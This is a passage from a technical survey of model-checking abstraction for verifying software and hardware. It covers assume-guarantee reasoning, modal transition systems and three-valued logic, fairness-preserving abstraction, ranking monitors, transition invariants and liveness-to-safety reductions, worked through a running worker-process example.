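That test covered one property and one way of dividing the system. Cobleigh, George Avrunin and Lori Clarke followed it in 2006 with a broader comparison, published in full as *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008). For each system and property, they tried every way of dividing the system in two, using learned assumptions and two verifiers, FLAVERS and LTSA. They then increased the number of repeated tasks in each system to see whether assume-guarantee reasoning could handle larger versions than a direct check of the whole system could.

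Assume-guarantee reasoning could verify larger systems than checking the whole system at once in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger. The 2006 version concluded that this result, though preliminary, raised doubts about the usefulness of assume-guarantee reasoning.

The study tried every two-way division, so an unlucky choice cannot explain the outcome. It did not test divisions into more parts or verifiers that store sets of states symbolically. The savings were probably small because the assumption must record everything about M₂ that matters to M₁. Cobleigh and colleagues had expected assumptions to stay small because well-designed components have narrow interfaces. When the interface is wide, the assumption can approach the size of M₂, and the tool must also search for it.

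Lamport makes a similar complaint about proofs by hand in *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*. He argues that dividing a proof along the boundaries between processes is one highly constrained choice among many, and that it usually creates extra work, which is justified only if a computer can do it. Later researchers tried to improve this trade-off. Nam and Alur had the tool choose the division too, in *Learning-based Symbolic Assume-guarantee Reasoning with Automatic Decomposition*, and Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker used L* to learn assumptions about probabilities, in *Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems using Learning*.

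### Assumptions about a neural component

Besides saving memory, separating components can help when one of them is hard to specify. An autonomous vehicle or aircraft may use a deep neural network to interpret camera images, and nobody can precisely specify the correct reading of every image. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed assume-guarantee reasoning for such systems, with the network as one component and the conventional software and machinery as the others.

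In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) treated everything except the network as M₁ and computed the weakest assumption about the network under which M₁ is safe. This assumption describes the output sequences of every network that would keep the system safe, so it does not change when engineers retrain the network. They demonstrated the method on an autonomous aviation case study with a complex perception network.

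Proving the remaining premise, that the actual network satisfies the assumption, would require covering all the image sequences the network might receive. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose to monitor the assumption at run time instead, and to extract from it local requirements for training and testing. Since the assumption is a safety property, a violation shows up after finitely many outputs. The system is then safe only if it can still respond in time, for example by handing over to a simpler controller, and a proof has to cover that response too. A monitor that has access only to the network's outputs can check only assumptions about those outputs. To check "the network is never wrong three times in a row", it would need another source for the true position.

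Other researchers replace the network with a statistical model of its errors. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) addresses the broader problem of systematically organizing the assumptions behind guarantees for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment.

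## May and must transitions and three-valued answers, 1988–2026

Grumberg and Long left the quantifier E out of their logic. Checking whether an operator can still stop the worker requires E, because P3 and P4 are both claims that some step is possible. Existential abstraction cannot prove such claims, because its models have steps that only some of the states merged into an abstract state can take.

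Keeping only the steps that every member can take causes the opposite problem, because the worker's model then has no step from busy to stopped and AG ¬stopped comes out true. Dams, Gerth and Grumberg, in *Abstract Interpretation of Reactive Systems* (1997), point out that a single step relation can preserve both kinds of formula only if it makes the model bisimilar to the system, which usually rules out a small model. They therefore give the model two step relations.

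### Two kinds of step

Kim Larsen and Bent Thomsen had introduced systems with two step relations in 1988 as a way to write loose specifications. In their modal transition systems, an implementation has to offer every must step and may offer no steps except the may steps. For an abstract model, the definitions are:

- a → b is a may step if some member of a has a step to some member of b;
- a → b is a must step if every member of a has a step to some member of b.

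The may steps are those of existential abstraction, and every must step is also a may step. In the worker's four-state model, the must steps are idle → busy, done → idle and stopped → stopped. The other three steps are only may steps because some busy states cannot take them. The state busy(1) has no step to a busy state, only busy(1) can step to done, and only busy(1) and busy(2) can step to stopped.

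Dams and colleagues call the may and must relations free and constrained. Their abstract states may overlap, so a model can contain both a precise state "busy with n ≤ 2" and a vaguer state "busy". A constrained step from an abstract state *a* leads to the most precise description of a minimal set of concrete states that every member of *a* can enter in one step. They prove that, under some finiteness conditions, this model is the best possible for its set of abstract states, meaning that any formula that can be proved with another sound model over the same states can also be proved with theirs.

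### The evaluation rules

With two kinds of step, a formula can be true, false or unknown at an abstract state a:

| Formula | True at a when | False at a when |
|---|---|---|
| label p | every member of a has p | no member of a has p |
| AX f | f is true at every may-successor of a | f is false at some must-successor of a |
| EX f | f is true at some must-successor of a | f is false at every may-successor of a |

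If neither condition holds, the value is unknown. Negation swaps true and false and leaves unknown unchanged. Under the order false < unknown < true, "and" takes the lower of two values and "or" the higher. The other CTL operators follow from applying AX and EX repeatedly. For example, AG f is true if f is true at every state reachable by may steps, and false if f is false at some state reachable by must steps.

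**Theorem.** A CTL* formula that is true or false in the abstract model has the same truth value in the concrete system.

The proof shows by induction that a definite value at a is also the value at every member s of a. For labels, this holds by definition. If EX f is true at a, then f is true at some must-successor b. Since s has a step to some t in b, f is true at t by the induction hypothesis. If EX f is false at a, then f is false at every may-successor of a. Any step s → t gives a may step from a to the abstract state of t, so f is false at t by the induction hypothesis. The cases for AX are the same with true and false exchanged. For CTL*, the proof matches whole paths instead of single steps. Every path of the system has a corresponding may path in the model, and the system can follow any must path of the model from any member of the path's first state.

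A formula is false of the system when it fails in some initial state. A false answer on the model guarantees this if every initial state of the model contains an initial state of the system. If the answer is unknown, the system may satisfy the formula or violate it.

Bruns and Godefroid, in *Model Checking Partial State Spaces with 3-Valued Temporal Logics* (1999), introduced this kind of evaluation for CTL to make use of searches that run out of time or memory. They put the uncertainty in the labels instead of the steps. Suppose a search of a worker with jobs of length up to one million has visited only idle, busy(1), busy(2), done and stopped. Their method replaces all unvisited states with a single state that has a loop and whose labels are all unknown. EF stopped is then true, because the visited states contain a path to stopped. P1 is true of the visited part but unknown overall, because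 the unvisited states could contain a violation.

Godefroid, Huth and Jagadeesan, in *Abstraction-based Model Checking using Modal Transition Systems* (2001), used modal transition systems for abstraction and showed how to generate them by adapting predicate abstraction. They report that checking an arbitrary formula on such a model has the same complexity as checking a universal formula on an ordinary abstraction. This is because two ordinary checks are enough. With the formula in negation normal form, a pessimistic check evaluates A over may steps and E over must steps, and counts unknown labels as false. If the formula passes, it is true. An optimistic check swaps the two kinds of step and counts unknown labels as true. If the formula fails this check, it is false. Each check takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula.

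### The four formulas again

On the four-state model, only P1 gets a definite answer. For P3, EX stopped is unknown at busy, because a may step leads from busy to stopped but no must step does. An ordinary check of the same four states wrongly reported P3 as true.

Splitting busy into the lengths {1, 2} and {3, 4, …} settles P3. No may step leads from {3, 4, …} to stopped, so EX stopped is false there. The step from idle to {3, 4, …} is a must step, because idle has only one member and that member can take a job of length 3. So P3 is false in the five-state model and, by the theorem, false of the infinite worker.

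| | Four-state model | With busy split into {1, 2} and {3, 4, …} | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | true | true | true |
| P2 | unknown | unknown | true |
| P3 | unknown | false | false |
| P4 | unknown | unknown | true |

When the answer is unknown, refinement requires choosing which state to split. Wang and Tamai's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Branching Time Abstract-Check-Refine Process* treats three-valued checking of CTL* as a game in which one player tries to verify the formula, another tries to refute it, and a third tries to show that the model leaves its truth value unknown. Only the third player can use may steps that are not also must steps, so the plays it wins help locate what needs refining, as spurious counterexamples do for universal formulas.

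### Must steps into sets

The four-state model has no must step out of busy, yet a busy worker is never stuck. Every busy(n) can step to another busy state or to done, but no single abstract state is a possible next state for all of them. In 1990 Larsen and Liu Xinxin allowed must steps that lead to a set of states, and in 2004 Sharon Shoham and Orna Grumberg brought the idea to abstraction refinement. An abstract state a has a must step to a set B of abstract states if every concrete state in a can step to a concrete state in some member of B. EX f is then true at a if a has a must step to some set B and f is true at every state in B.

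The worker's model has a must step from busy to the set {busy, done}, and another to {busy, stopped}. The first makes EX ¬stopped true at busy, so every busy worker can take at least one more step without being stopped. P3 remains unknown because there is no must step from busy to {stopped} alone.

Splitting a state can also destroy ordinary must steps. *Stuttering Abstraction for Model Checking* (Nejati, Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2005) discusses a program that starts with a positive whole number x. The first line adds 5 to x if x > 5, and 10 otherwise. A loop then sets x to −1 if x is odd and adds 1 if x is even. The question is whether x can ever be 0 or less. The first model records only the current line and whether x is positive. It has a must step from line 1 to "line 2, x positive", but the answer is unknown. Adding the predicate "x is odd" does not help.

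Adding the predicate loses information. If x is 1, line 1 produces 11, which is odd, and if x is 7, it produces 12, which is even. So the state "line 1, x odd" has a may step to each half of the old target and a must step to neither. The formula EX(line 2) was true in the smaller model and is now unknown. A must step to the set containing both halves makes it true again. In general, if must steps can go into sets, splitting a state never turns a definite answer into an unknown one, because every old must step becomes a must step into the set of pieces.

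The number of must steps to sets of abstract states can grow exponentially. Suppose a merged state has 20 members, each with steps to two abstract states that no other member can reach. Choosing exactly one of the two targets for each member gives a smallest possible target of a must step, and there are 2²⁰, or about a million, such sets. A tool can avoid listing them by working on one formula at a time. To evaluate EX f at an abstract state a, it only needs to check whether every member of a has a step into the union of the abstract states where f is true. But it must then return to the concrete program for each such check, instead of building the model once and checking every formula on it.

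### Thorough semantics

The rules evaluate a formula piece by piece, which can lose information that the model contains. With the step from busy to {busy, done}, the formula EX(busy ∨ done) is true at busy, but the equivalent formula EX busy ∨ EX done is unknown because each half is unknown. Bruns and Godefroid noted that even a tautology can evaluate to unknown. The formula EX stopped ∨ ¬EX stopped does so at busy.

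A year later, *Generalized Model Checking*, by Bruns and Godefroid, proposed what is now called thorough semantics, which avoids this defect. A completion of an abstract model is a fully specified system that has all the behaviour the model requires and none that it excludes. Under thorough semantics, a formula is true if every completion satisfies it, false if none does, and unknown only if some do and others do not. Equivalent formulas therefore always get the same answer.

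Generalized model checking can take longer than ordinary three-valued checking because it has to reason about all completions. *Automatic Abstraction Using Generalized Model Checking*, by Godefroid and Jagadeesan, describes the task as checking whether some concretization, or completion, of the abstraction satisfies the formula. If the abstraction is a single state with a loop and all its labels unknown, every system is a completion of it, so the question is whether the formula is satisfiable at all. For CTL, deciding satisfiability takes time exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case, while ordinary three-valued checking takes time proportional to that length.

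For the worker, P2, P3 and P4 are also unknown under thorough semantics, even if one adds the two steps into sets. U, the worker that takes only jobs of length 1, is a completion of the four-state model and satisfies P3, while the full worker violates it. The variant that can also stay busy forever is another completion, and it violates P2 and P4, which the full worker satisfies. The model leaves out the facts that decide these formulas, so a more precise evaluation of the same model cannot settle them.

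### True formulas that no finite model proves

Splitting states settled P3, but it can never settle P4, even though P4 is true of the worker. Suppose a finite model with k states and ordinary may and must steps proves P4. Since idle can step to every busy(n) and the model has finitely many states, some abstract state a, reachable by may steps, contains infinitely many of the states busy(n). EF stopped is true at a, so a path of at most k − 1 must steps leads from a to stopped. Every member of a can follow this path and stop within k − 1 steps. But since a contains infinitely many busy(n), it contains one with n > k, which needs at least n − 1 steps to reach stopped, a contradiction.

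Dams and Namjoshi (2004), in *The Existence of Finite Abstractions for Branching Time Model Checking*, applied this argument to a program that repeatedly increases or decreases an integer by 1 and can therefore always reach 0. They call an abstraction method complete for a class of formulas if every true formula in the class has a finite abstract model that proves it. They showed that simulation, bisimulation, modal transition systems and mixed transition systems are all incomplete for existential formulas, both safety and liveness. Fairness conditions make simulation complete for universal formulas but do not help with existential ones.

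Dams and Namjoshi point out that the small-model theorems of temporal logic do not solve the problem. These theorems guarantee a finite model for every satisfiable CTL formula, but that model need not be an abstraction of the given system. For example, a single stopped state with a loop satisfies P4, but this does not show that the worker does.

Steps into sets remove part of the incompleteness. The formula AG(busy → E[busy W done]), where W is the weak until, means that a busy worker always has a run that stays busy until it is done. The worker satisfies it, since every job can count down, but the argument above can be adapted to show that no finite model with ordinary must steps proves it. The must step from busy to {busy, done} does prove it, because the run is still busy or done wherever that step leads. Steps into sets still cannot prove P4, because EF stopped requires a run that reaches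 stopped, whereas a weak until can hold on a run that is busy for ever. If steps into sets made EF stopped true at a, all members of a would again reach stopped within some fixed number of steps.

Nejati and colleagues proved P4 on the four-state model by changing the definition of a must step. They allow one from a to b if every member of a can reach b by a finite path that stays in a until it reaches b. Every busy(n) can count down to busy(2) or busy(1) and then stop, so the model gets a must step from busy to stopped, and P4 is true. The theorem then covers only formulas without X, so it no longer applies to P3. The tool also has to establish the new step for infinitely many job lengths, which takes the same countdown argument as proving P4 directly. Dams and Namjoshi show that matching one step with several does not give completeness in general. Their counterexample is a system whose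 runs alternate between two labels an unbounded number of times before reaching a goal.

### Choices, ranks and focus

Namjoshi (2003), in *Abstraction for Branching Time Properties*, had located the missing information by comparing abstract models with proofs. His method abstracts the program together with an automaton for the formula. Where the formula contains "and" or A, the abstraction may add steps, and where it contains "or" or E, it may only remove them. He showed that if a finite model of this kind establishes the formula, one can read off a proof about the original program, and that this proof has two special features:

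- **Uniform choices.** Wherever the proof has to pick one side of an "or" or one next step for an E, all members of an abstract state make the same choice.
- **Bounded progress.** The ranks that measure how far the program is from its goal take only finitely many values.

The natural proof of P4 has neither feature. Workers with n ≤ 2 go to stopped while the others count down, and the rank, n, is unbounded.

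Predicate abstraction tools that find their own predicates usually start with those in the formula and repeatedly add the conditions under which a program step makes the existing ones true. Namjoshi proves that this procedure, combined with his abstraction, succeeds exactly when the formula has a proof with uniform choices, bounded progress and invariants built from these predicates. It always succeeds if the program has a finite bisimulation quotient that keeps the labels in the formula, but the full worker has no such quotient.

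To prove the remaining formulas, the user supplies two kinds of hint. Choice predicates divide the members of an abstract state according to the step they should take, here n ≤ 2 for stopping and n ≥ 3 for counting down. A rank function, here n, marks the steps that make progress. The check ignores any infinite run that eventually takes only such steps, because the program has no such run. With suitable hints, every true property that an automaton of this kind can express has a finite abstract model that proves it. Namjoshi's proof takes the hints from an existing proof that the program has the property, so the theorem guarantees that a finite model exists but gives no general way to find one. No algorithm can do so in general, because verification is undecidable even for simple invariants.

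Dams and Namjoshi later built the choices into the model. Their focused transition systems have may and must steps and a focus operation, which replaces an abstract state with a set of more precise states that together cover it. A reverse operation, de-focus, moves from a precise state to a vaguer one. For P4, focus splits busy into "n ≤ 2" and "n ≥ 3". Every member of "n ≤ 2" can step to stopped, and every member of "n ≥ 3" can step back into the vaguer state busy. A fairness condition, justified because n decreases, rules out following this loop for ever.

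With this extension, the method is complete for all of CTL and the μ-calculus. For every formula, the completeness proof constructs a single focused system that satisfies the formula and abstracts every system that satisfies it. Grumberg and Long's maximal models do the same for universal formulas, but they can be exponentially large, while the focused system for a CTL formula grows linearly with the formula's length. Focused systems could therefore be useful even for universal formulas.

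### How refinement changes the truth of a formula

A tool that uses ordinary existential abstraction, with one kind of step for both A and E, can still evaluate any CTL formula on its model. Piribauer and Zschuppe (2026), in *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement*, study how the answers change as the tool refines the model. In the worker example, P3 is true in the four-state model and becomes false once a refinement separates some job lengths of 3 or more from lengths 1 and 2. It then stays false, because no further splitting gives those states a step to stopped.

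Piribauer and Zschuppe call a formula like ¬P3 a button, meaning that some refinement can always make it true and it then stays true. A switch is a formula that further refinement can always make true and can always make false again. They construct a switch from a system with infinitely many groups of similar paths. Roughly, the formula is true when some group has exactly one path separated from the rest. Separating a second path in that group makes it false, and separating one path in an untouched group makes it true again. Because there are infinitely many groups, this can continue indefinitely.

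They then ask which general laws govern these changes, whatever the formula. For the finite abstractions of any given system, three laws always hold:

1. A formula that is true now is true in some refinement, because every model counts as a refinement of itself.
2. Whatever one can achieve by refining twice, one can achieve by refining once.
3. If some refinement makes a formula permanently true, then every other refinement can be refined further until the formula is true there too.

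The third law holds because any two finite abstractions of the same system have a common finite refinement. Together with the basic rules of modal logic, these laws make up the system S4.2. Piribauer and Zschuppe construct a transition system whose finite abstractions obey exactly the laws of S4.2. Every general law of refinement that holds for CTL formulas therefore also holds for arbitrary properties of models.

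Another useful law would be that if every refinement can be refined further to make a formula true, then some refinement makes it true in all later refinements. This law holds when the concrete system counts among its abstractions, because no abstraction of the system refines it any further. It fails for finite abstractions because of switches, which are formulas that further refinement can always make true or false. A refinement loop for general CTL formulas could therefore alternate between true and false forever, without reaching a finite model whose answer is final.

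Piribauer and Zschuppe call their results negative "to some degree". They built the system specifically for the proof, and other systems may obey further laws, which they leave for later work. The third law already lets a tool prove f ∧ g by finding one refinement that makes f permanently true and another that makes g permanently true, without building their common refinement. Showing that a formula is permanently true is difficult because the claim covers all further refinements, but a three-valued evaluation gives a sufficient test. If f evaluates to true, it is true of every refinement, including those the tool has not built.

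## Why finite abstractions lose liveness, and how it is recovered, 2000–2025

P2, AG(busy → AF(done ∨ stopped)), is a universal formula and true of the worker, so the ACTL* theorem covers it. Yet it is false in the four-state abstract model, and splitting busy did not help. Three different things can go wrong with a liveness property under abstraction, and they are easy to confuse:

- Merging states creates a loop. The model then violates a property that the system satisfies. The theorem is still sound, but it has nothing to transfer.
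- The relation between system and model ignores endless stuttering, or compares only finite runs. The model may then satisfy a property that the system violates.
- The system satisfies the property only under a fairness assumption, and the model lacks this assumption or contains a wrong version of it.

### Every finite model of the worker has a loop

Suppose a system M can take arbitrarily long to reach a goal, meaning that for every N, some path from an initial state begins with N states that lack the label goal. Then any finite system A that simulates M and keeps the label goal has an endless path that never reaches the goal.

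To prove this, take a path of M whose first k + 1 states lack the goal label, and lift it to a path a₀a₁a₂… of A. Related states have equal labels, so a₀, …, aₖ lack the goal label too. A has only k states, so two of these k + 1 positions hold the same state, and aᵢ = aⱼ for some i < j ≤ k. A can therefore go from a₀ to aⱼ and then repeat the stretch from aᵢ to aⱼ forever. This path avoids the goal, so AF goal is false in A.

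For P2, a worker that takes a job of length k + 1 passes through k + 1 busy states in a row. Two of them correspond to the same state of A, so A can stay busy for ever. P2 is therefore false in every finite system that simulates the worker, including every existential abstraction that keeps the labels. Splitting busy into {1}, …, {m} and {m+1, m+2, …} only moves the loop to the last class, because busy(m+2) steps to busy(m+1). Refinement from counterexamples would keep splitting for ever. If no job is longer than one million, a finite model that proves P2 exists, but it needs at least a million busy states.

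*Using Abstraction to Verify Arbitrary Temporal Properties* (Pnueli, 2008) gives the example of a program that subtracts 1 from a number y until y is 0. Its runs all end but can be arbitrarily long, which is impossible for a finite-state program.

An invariant is a formula AG p where p describes single states. If an invariant is true of a system, there is always a finite abstraction that proves it, which is not guaranteed for liveness properties. Merging all reachable states into one class and all unreachable states into another gives a model with at most two states. This model proves AG p because every reachable state satisfies p and no step leads from the reachable class to the unreachable one. Finding the set of reachable states may still be as hard as the original proof.

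### Relations that let the model stand still

Simulation matches steps one for one, so every infinite run of the system corresponds to an infinite run of the model. People who verify concurrent programs often use a looser relation, forward simulation, in which the model may take no step when the system takes an internal one.

For example, there is a forward simulation from the variant with the extra state busy(∞) to U, the worker that takes only jobs of length 1. U stays in the same state whenever the variant steps from one busy state to another, and matches every other step directly. But U satisfies P2 and the variant does not.

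Derrick, Doherty and colleagues (2021) found this gap in a published theorem by Hagit Attiya and Constantin Enea. The theorem equated forward simulation with a notion of refinement meant to preserve all hyperproperties, even when an adversary decides which thread runs next. The counterexample is an operation that adds a number to a shared variable and returns the old value. The implementation loads the value, computes the sum, and stores it only if no other thread has interfered. Otherwise it tries again. Derrick and colleagues chose a version of these instructions in which a second thread's load is enough to make the first thread's store fail, so a scheduler that keeps alternating the loads of two threads makes both retry forever. With an ideal object whose additions happen in a single step, both threads always finish, yet there is a forward simulation from the implementation to that object.

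Their repair adds a well-founded order on the system's states, meaning one without infinite descending chains. Whenever the system steps and the model does not, the system must move to a lower state. Ordering the worker's busy states by n meets this condition. No order meets it in the variant, because busy(∞) steps to itself and would have to be lower than itself. The condition serves the same purpose as the divergence clause for stuttering quotients. Derrick and colleagues prove that this stronger relation implies the refinement notion, and leave open whether the converse holds.

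A relation that matches infinite runs can still fail to preserve liveness if only some of those runs count. Attie (2018), in *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems*, considers a database that must answer every query. An implementation run counts only if every message arrives and every process gets its turn, and a specification run counts only if every query gets an answer. Simulation matches each implementation run to some specification run, but a query may wait forever in that matching run.

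Attie defines live runs using pairs of state sets, Red and Green. For each pair, a run that visits Red infinitely often must also visit Green infinitely often. A proof translates the specification's pairs into pairs over the implementation's states and derives these from the implementation's own conditions. This requires reasoning only about single states and finite stretches of a run, whereas earlier simulation methods for liveness required reasoning about entire runs.

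### Carrying fairness into the model

*Control and data abstraction* (Kesten and Pnueli, 2000) also uses pairs of this kind. Its systems have two kinds of fairness requirement. A justice requirement is a set J of states that a run must visit infinitely often. A compassion requirement is a pair (p, q) such that a run that visits p infinitely often must also visit q infinitely often. Kesten and Pnueli note that the earlier work on abstraction by Clarke, Grumberg and Long did not explicitly consider what happens to such requirements.

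Suppose the worker can also wait by taking an extra step from idle to idle. The formula AG(idle → AF busy) is then false, because the worker can wait forever. If the worker can be assumed not to do so, the justice requirement "not idle" rules out that run and the formula holds. Without this requirement, no refinement can make the formula hold, because the endless wait does not come from merging states.

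An abstraction has to weaken fairness requirements, so that every fair run of the system remains fair in the model. Kesten and Pnueli give these rules:

- A justice requirement J becomes the set of abstract states with at least one member in J.
- A compassion requirement (p, q) becomes a pair of sets. The first contains the abstract states whose members are all in p, and the second contains those with at least one member in q.

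The word "all" in the second rule is essential. An example is the variant with busy(∞), under the requirement that a worker which is infinitely often within reach of a stop, with n ≤ 2, is also infinitely often stopped. A run that stays at busy(∞) never has n ≤ 2, so it is fair, and AF stopped is false. If the four-state model were built with "at least one" instead of "all", busy would count as within reach of a stop because it has a member with n ≤ 2. Any fair run that is busy infinitely often would then have to stop. Every run that never stops is busy infinitely often, so AF stopped would wrongly come out true. Under the correct rule, busy does not count because not all of its members have n ≤ 2. The requirement then has no effect on the model, and the check fails, as it should.

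The formula must be abstracted with the same care, but in the opposite direction. Pnueli (2004), in *Keys in Formal Verification*, considers a program in which y starts at 0 and only grows, and an abstraction that keeps only the sign of y. Translating the false claim that y always lies between 0 and 10 as "y is always zero or positive" is unsound, because the translation is true of the model. The sound translation keeps only the abstract values whose concrete values all lie between 0 and 10. This gives "y is always zero", which is false of the model. When both the system and the formula follow these rules, a temporal formula is true of the system if its translation is true of the model.

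### Ranking monitors

The model must keep the loop that merging creates, but a fairness requirement can exclude the runs that follow it for ever. Kesten and Pnueli derive such a requirement from the number that decreases in an ordinary liveness proof.

1. Choose a ranking function δ, which gives each state a natural number.
2. Add a monitor to the system, a component that watches each step and records whether δ went up, went down or stayed the same.
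3. Add the compassion requirement (down, up): if δ goes down infinitely often, it also goes up infinitely often.
4. Abstract the system together with the monitor. The monitor has only three values, so the abstraction can keep it unchanged.
5. Check the formula on the fair paths of the resulting finite model.

The monitor only observes the system, and the requirement in step 3 excludes no runs. A natural number cannot decrease infinitely often but increase only finitely often, because after its last increase it would have to keep decreasing forever. So a formula that holds for all fair runs of the monitored system also holds for all runs of the original.

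For the worker, let δ be n in state busy(n) and 0 in every other state. When the monitor starts at "same", the abstraction that forgets n has six reachable states.

| Label and last change of δ | Can step to |
|---|---|
| idle, same | busy, up |
| busy, up | busy, down; done, down; stopped, down |
| busy, down | busy, down; done, down; stopped, down |
| done, down | idle, same |
| stopped, down | stopped, same |
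| stopped, same | stopped, same |

The model can still stay busy forever, but only by looping at "busy, down". On that path δ goes down infinitely often and goes up only once, so the path is not fair. Every fair path that visits a busy state later reaches done or stopped, so P2 is true. The path that repeats idle, busy and done forever remains fair because each new job makes δ go up. With fairness, a six-state model is therefore enough to prove P2 for jobs of every length, which no finite model without fairness can do.

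Choosing δ can take some thought. Kesten and Pnueli's example repeats two instructions while y > 1: subtract 2 from y, then either add 1 or do nothing. With δ = y, the model has a fair path on which δ alternately falls and rises, so the check fails. If δ is y + 1 between the two instructions and y elsewhere, the subtraction lowers δ by 1 and the other instruction never raises it, so the check succeeds, proving that the program halts.

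In concurrent programs, a liveness proof often needs a justice assumption as well as a rank. In a 2004 example of Pnueli's, one process keeps increasing y until another process sets x to 1, and then counts y down. Until the second process moves, no step of the first brings termination closer. The proof therefore needs the justice assumption that the second process eventually moves, as well as a rank for the countdown.

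Is this more than a traditional proof in disguise? Pnueli raised the objection himself in 2008. His answer was that people can often name the quantities that matter without knowing how to combine them. He gave a program with two nested loops, in which the outer loop counts x down and the inner loop counts y down from a new, arbitrary value each time. A traditional proof of termination uses a ranking function with three components, one of which is

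5x + 4·at₇ + 3·at₁ + 2·at₂ + at₃₋₅,

where each "at" term is 1 when the program is at the lines named and 0 otherwise. With monitors it is enough to name x and y. The model checker works out how they combine, and an algorithm can afterwards read a complete ranking function off the finite model.

Counterexamples can also suggest the missing rank. A violation of a liveness property in a finite model has the shape of a lasso, a finite path followed by a loop. Replaying one round of the loop in the system has three possible outcomes:

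- The replay returns to exactly the state where the loop began. The system really violates the property.
- The replay gets stuck. Ordinary refinement then splits a merged state.
- The replay gets all the way round but arrives in a different concrete state. Pnueli calls this a spiral. The tool then looks for an expression that decreases on every such round and adds a monitor for it.

In the worker, one round of the loop on busy leads from, say, busy(7) to busy(6), and n is the decreasing expression.

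Kesten and Pnueli, in *Verification by Augmented Finitary Abstraction*, prove that the method is complete for linear-time properties. If a system satisfies an LTL formula, then some monitor that excludes no runs, together with some finite abstraction, gives a model that satisfies the abstracted formula. Kesten and Pnueli's *Erratum* (2002) to the paper matters for anyone who relies on the details. Kesten, Pnueli and Vardi (2001), in *Verification by augmented abstraction*, derive the LTL result from a more general result about automata.

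As with Namjoshi's hints, the theorem guarantees that a suitable monitor and abstraction exist but gives no general way to find them. Pnueli describes the method as complete relative to deductive proof, because the monitor and abstraction come from an existing proof of the property. A single natural number is not always enough as a rank. The nested loops need the pair (x, y) in lexicographic order, where y may increase whenever x decreases. The theorem covers only linear time, so it does not apply to P4, which needs choice predicates as well as a rank.

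### Transition invariants

In 2004 Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko avoided combining the ranks by considering pairs of states on the same run instead of single steps. A transition invariant is a relation T that contains every pair (s, t) such that s is reachable and t comes one or more steps after s.

**Theorem.** A program terminates exactly when it has a transition invariant that is a finite union T₁ ∪ … ∪ Tₘ of well-founded relations.

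If the program terminates, the set of all such pairs is itself well-founded and serves as T. For the other direction, suppose there is an infinite run s₀s₁s₂… For every i < j, the pair (sᵢ, sⱼ) lies in one of the relations T₁, …, Tₘ, which we can treat as the pair's colour. By Ramsey's theorem, some infinite subsequence has all its pairs in the same colour, say T₁. That subsequence is an infinite descending chain in T₁, which contradicts the well-foundedness of T₁.

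T has to cover pairs of states that are many steps apart. A program that alternates forever between states 0 and 1 has only the steps 0 → 1 and 1 → 0, and each alone is a well-founded relation. But after two steps the program is back at 0, and no well-founded relation contains the pair (0, 0).

In the nested loops, between any two visits to the same program line, either x has decreased, or x is unchanged and y has decreased. The relations "x decreased" and "y decreased" are both well-founded on the natural numbers, so their union proves termination without the need to work out which takes precedence. Podelski and Rybalchenko showed that the rule also covers other liveness properties, under fairness assumptions where necessary.

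Terminator, a tool that Byron Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko presented in 2006, automates the rule for C programs. It starts with T empty. It modifies the program to save a copy of its variables at an arbitrary moment, then uses a safety checker to test whether a later visit to the same line can produce a pair outside T. If so, the checker returns a path around a loop. Terminator looks for a ranking function for that path, adds the corresponding relation to T and repeats the check. For the worker, the first path might lead from busy(7) to busy(6). The relation "n decreased" covers it, and the next check finds no uncovered pair.

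If Terminator finds no ranking function for a path, it reports a possible failure to terminate, which may be a false alarm. Cook and colleagues reported that it could handle program fragments of more than 20,000 lines, with nested loops and pointers. They tested it on the routines through which Windows calls device drivers. These routines must eventually return control, or the computer hangs.

### Searching for a repeated state

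Terminator turns a liveness question into the safety question of whether the program can reach an uncovered pair. In 2002, Armin Biere, Cyrille Artho and Viktor Schuppan described a simpler reduction for finite systems. If a finite system violates a liveness property, it has a lasso that violates it. The reduction therefore adds a second copy of the state variables, saves the current state there at an arbitrary moment, and checks whether that state can recur without the goal occurring in between. Such a repetition exists if and only if the property fails, so the reduction is exact. It doubles the number of state variables, which in the worst case squares the number of states.

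The reduction from liveness to safety fails for infinite systems because a run can continue forever without repeating a state, as when a worker counts upwards forever. The absence of repeated states therefore doesn't prove termination. If states are compared through a function with finitely many values, every infinite run must repeat a value. But Padon, Hoenicke and colleagues (2021) point out in *Temporal Prophecy for Proving Temporal Properties of Infinite-State Systems* that, by the same pigeonhole argument, a terminating run longer than the number of values also repeats one, so a repeated value doesn't show that a run is infinite.

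In 2018 Oded Padon and others proposed choosing the finite abstraction during the run instead of beforehand. The method chooses it at a freeze point, so it can depend on everything that has happened in the run so far. The method then searches for a run with two later states that the abstraction does not distinguish. This run must also satisfy every fairness requirement at least once before the freeze point and at least once between the two states. If no such run exists, the property holds.

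This is enough for P2. When the worker takes a job, n is known, so the abstraction can distinguish all lengths up to n, and no busy state of that job recurs. In general, the method can prove that something eventually happens if the number of steps remaining at the freeze point has a finite bound, which may differ from run to run.

The method fails when the bound is not yet settled at the freeze point. Padon and colleagues' example is the ticket protocol, an idealized form of a lock in the Linux kernel. Threads draw numbers and enter a critical section in that order. On entering, a thread receives some finite number of tasks, and it leaves when it has done them all. Suppose the freeze point comes when thread t starts to wait. The threads ahead of t have not yet received their tasks, so the abstraction does not record how many tasks they will get. One of these threads can then enter and work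 through its tasks while the abstract state stays the same. The search reports a loop, although every waiting thread eventually enters.

Their remedy is a prophecy variable, which records the truth value of a formula about the future. For a formula "always p", they add a variable r with two constraints. At each step, r is true exactly when p is true now and r is true in the next state. And infinitely often, either r is true or p is false, so r cannot stay false for ever while p stays true. Here the useful prophecy is "some thread eventually enters the critical section and stays there for ever". The proof then has two cases:

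- **The prophecy is true.** The method delays the freeze point until that thread is inside for good. Its number of tasks is now fixed, so it must leave after finitely many steps, which is a contradiction.
- **The prophecy is false.** Every thread is outside the critical section infinitely often. This acts as an additional fairness requirement, and under it the wait of t depends only on the finite number of threads ahead of it.

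Padon and colleagues prove that prophecy lets the method establish strictly more properties. They built it into Ivy, a verification tool. The user supplies the invariant for the resulting safety problem, and Ivy derives the prophecy formulas from that invariant.

### Rankings that nobody writes down

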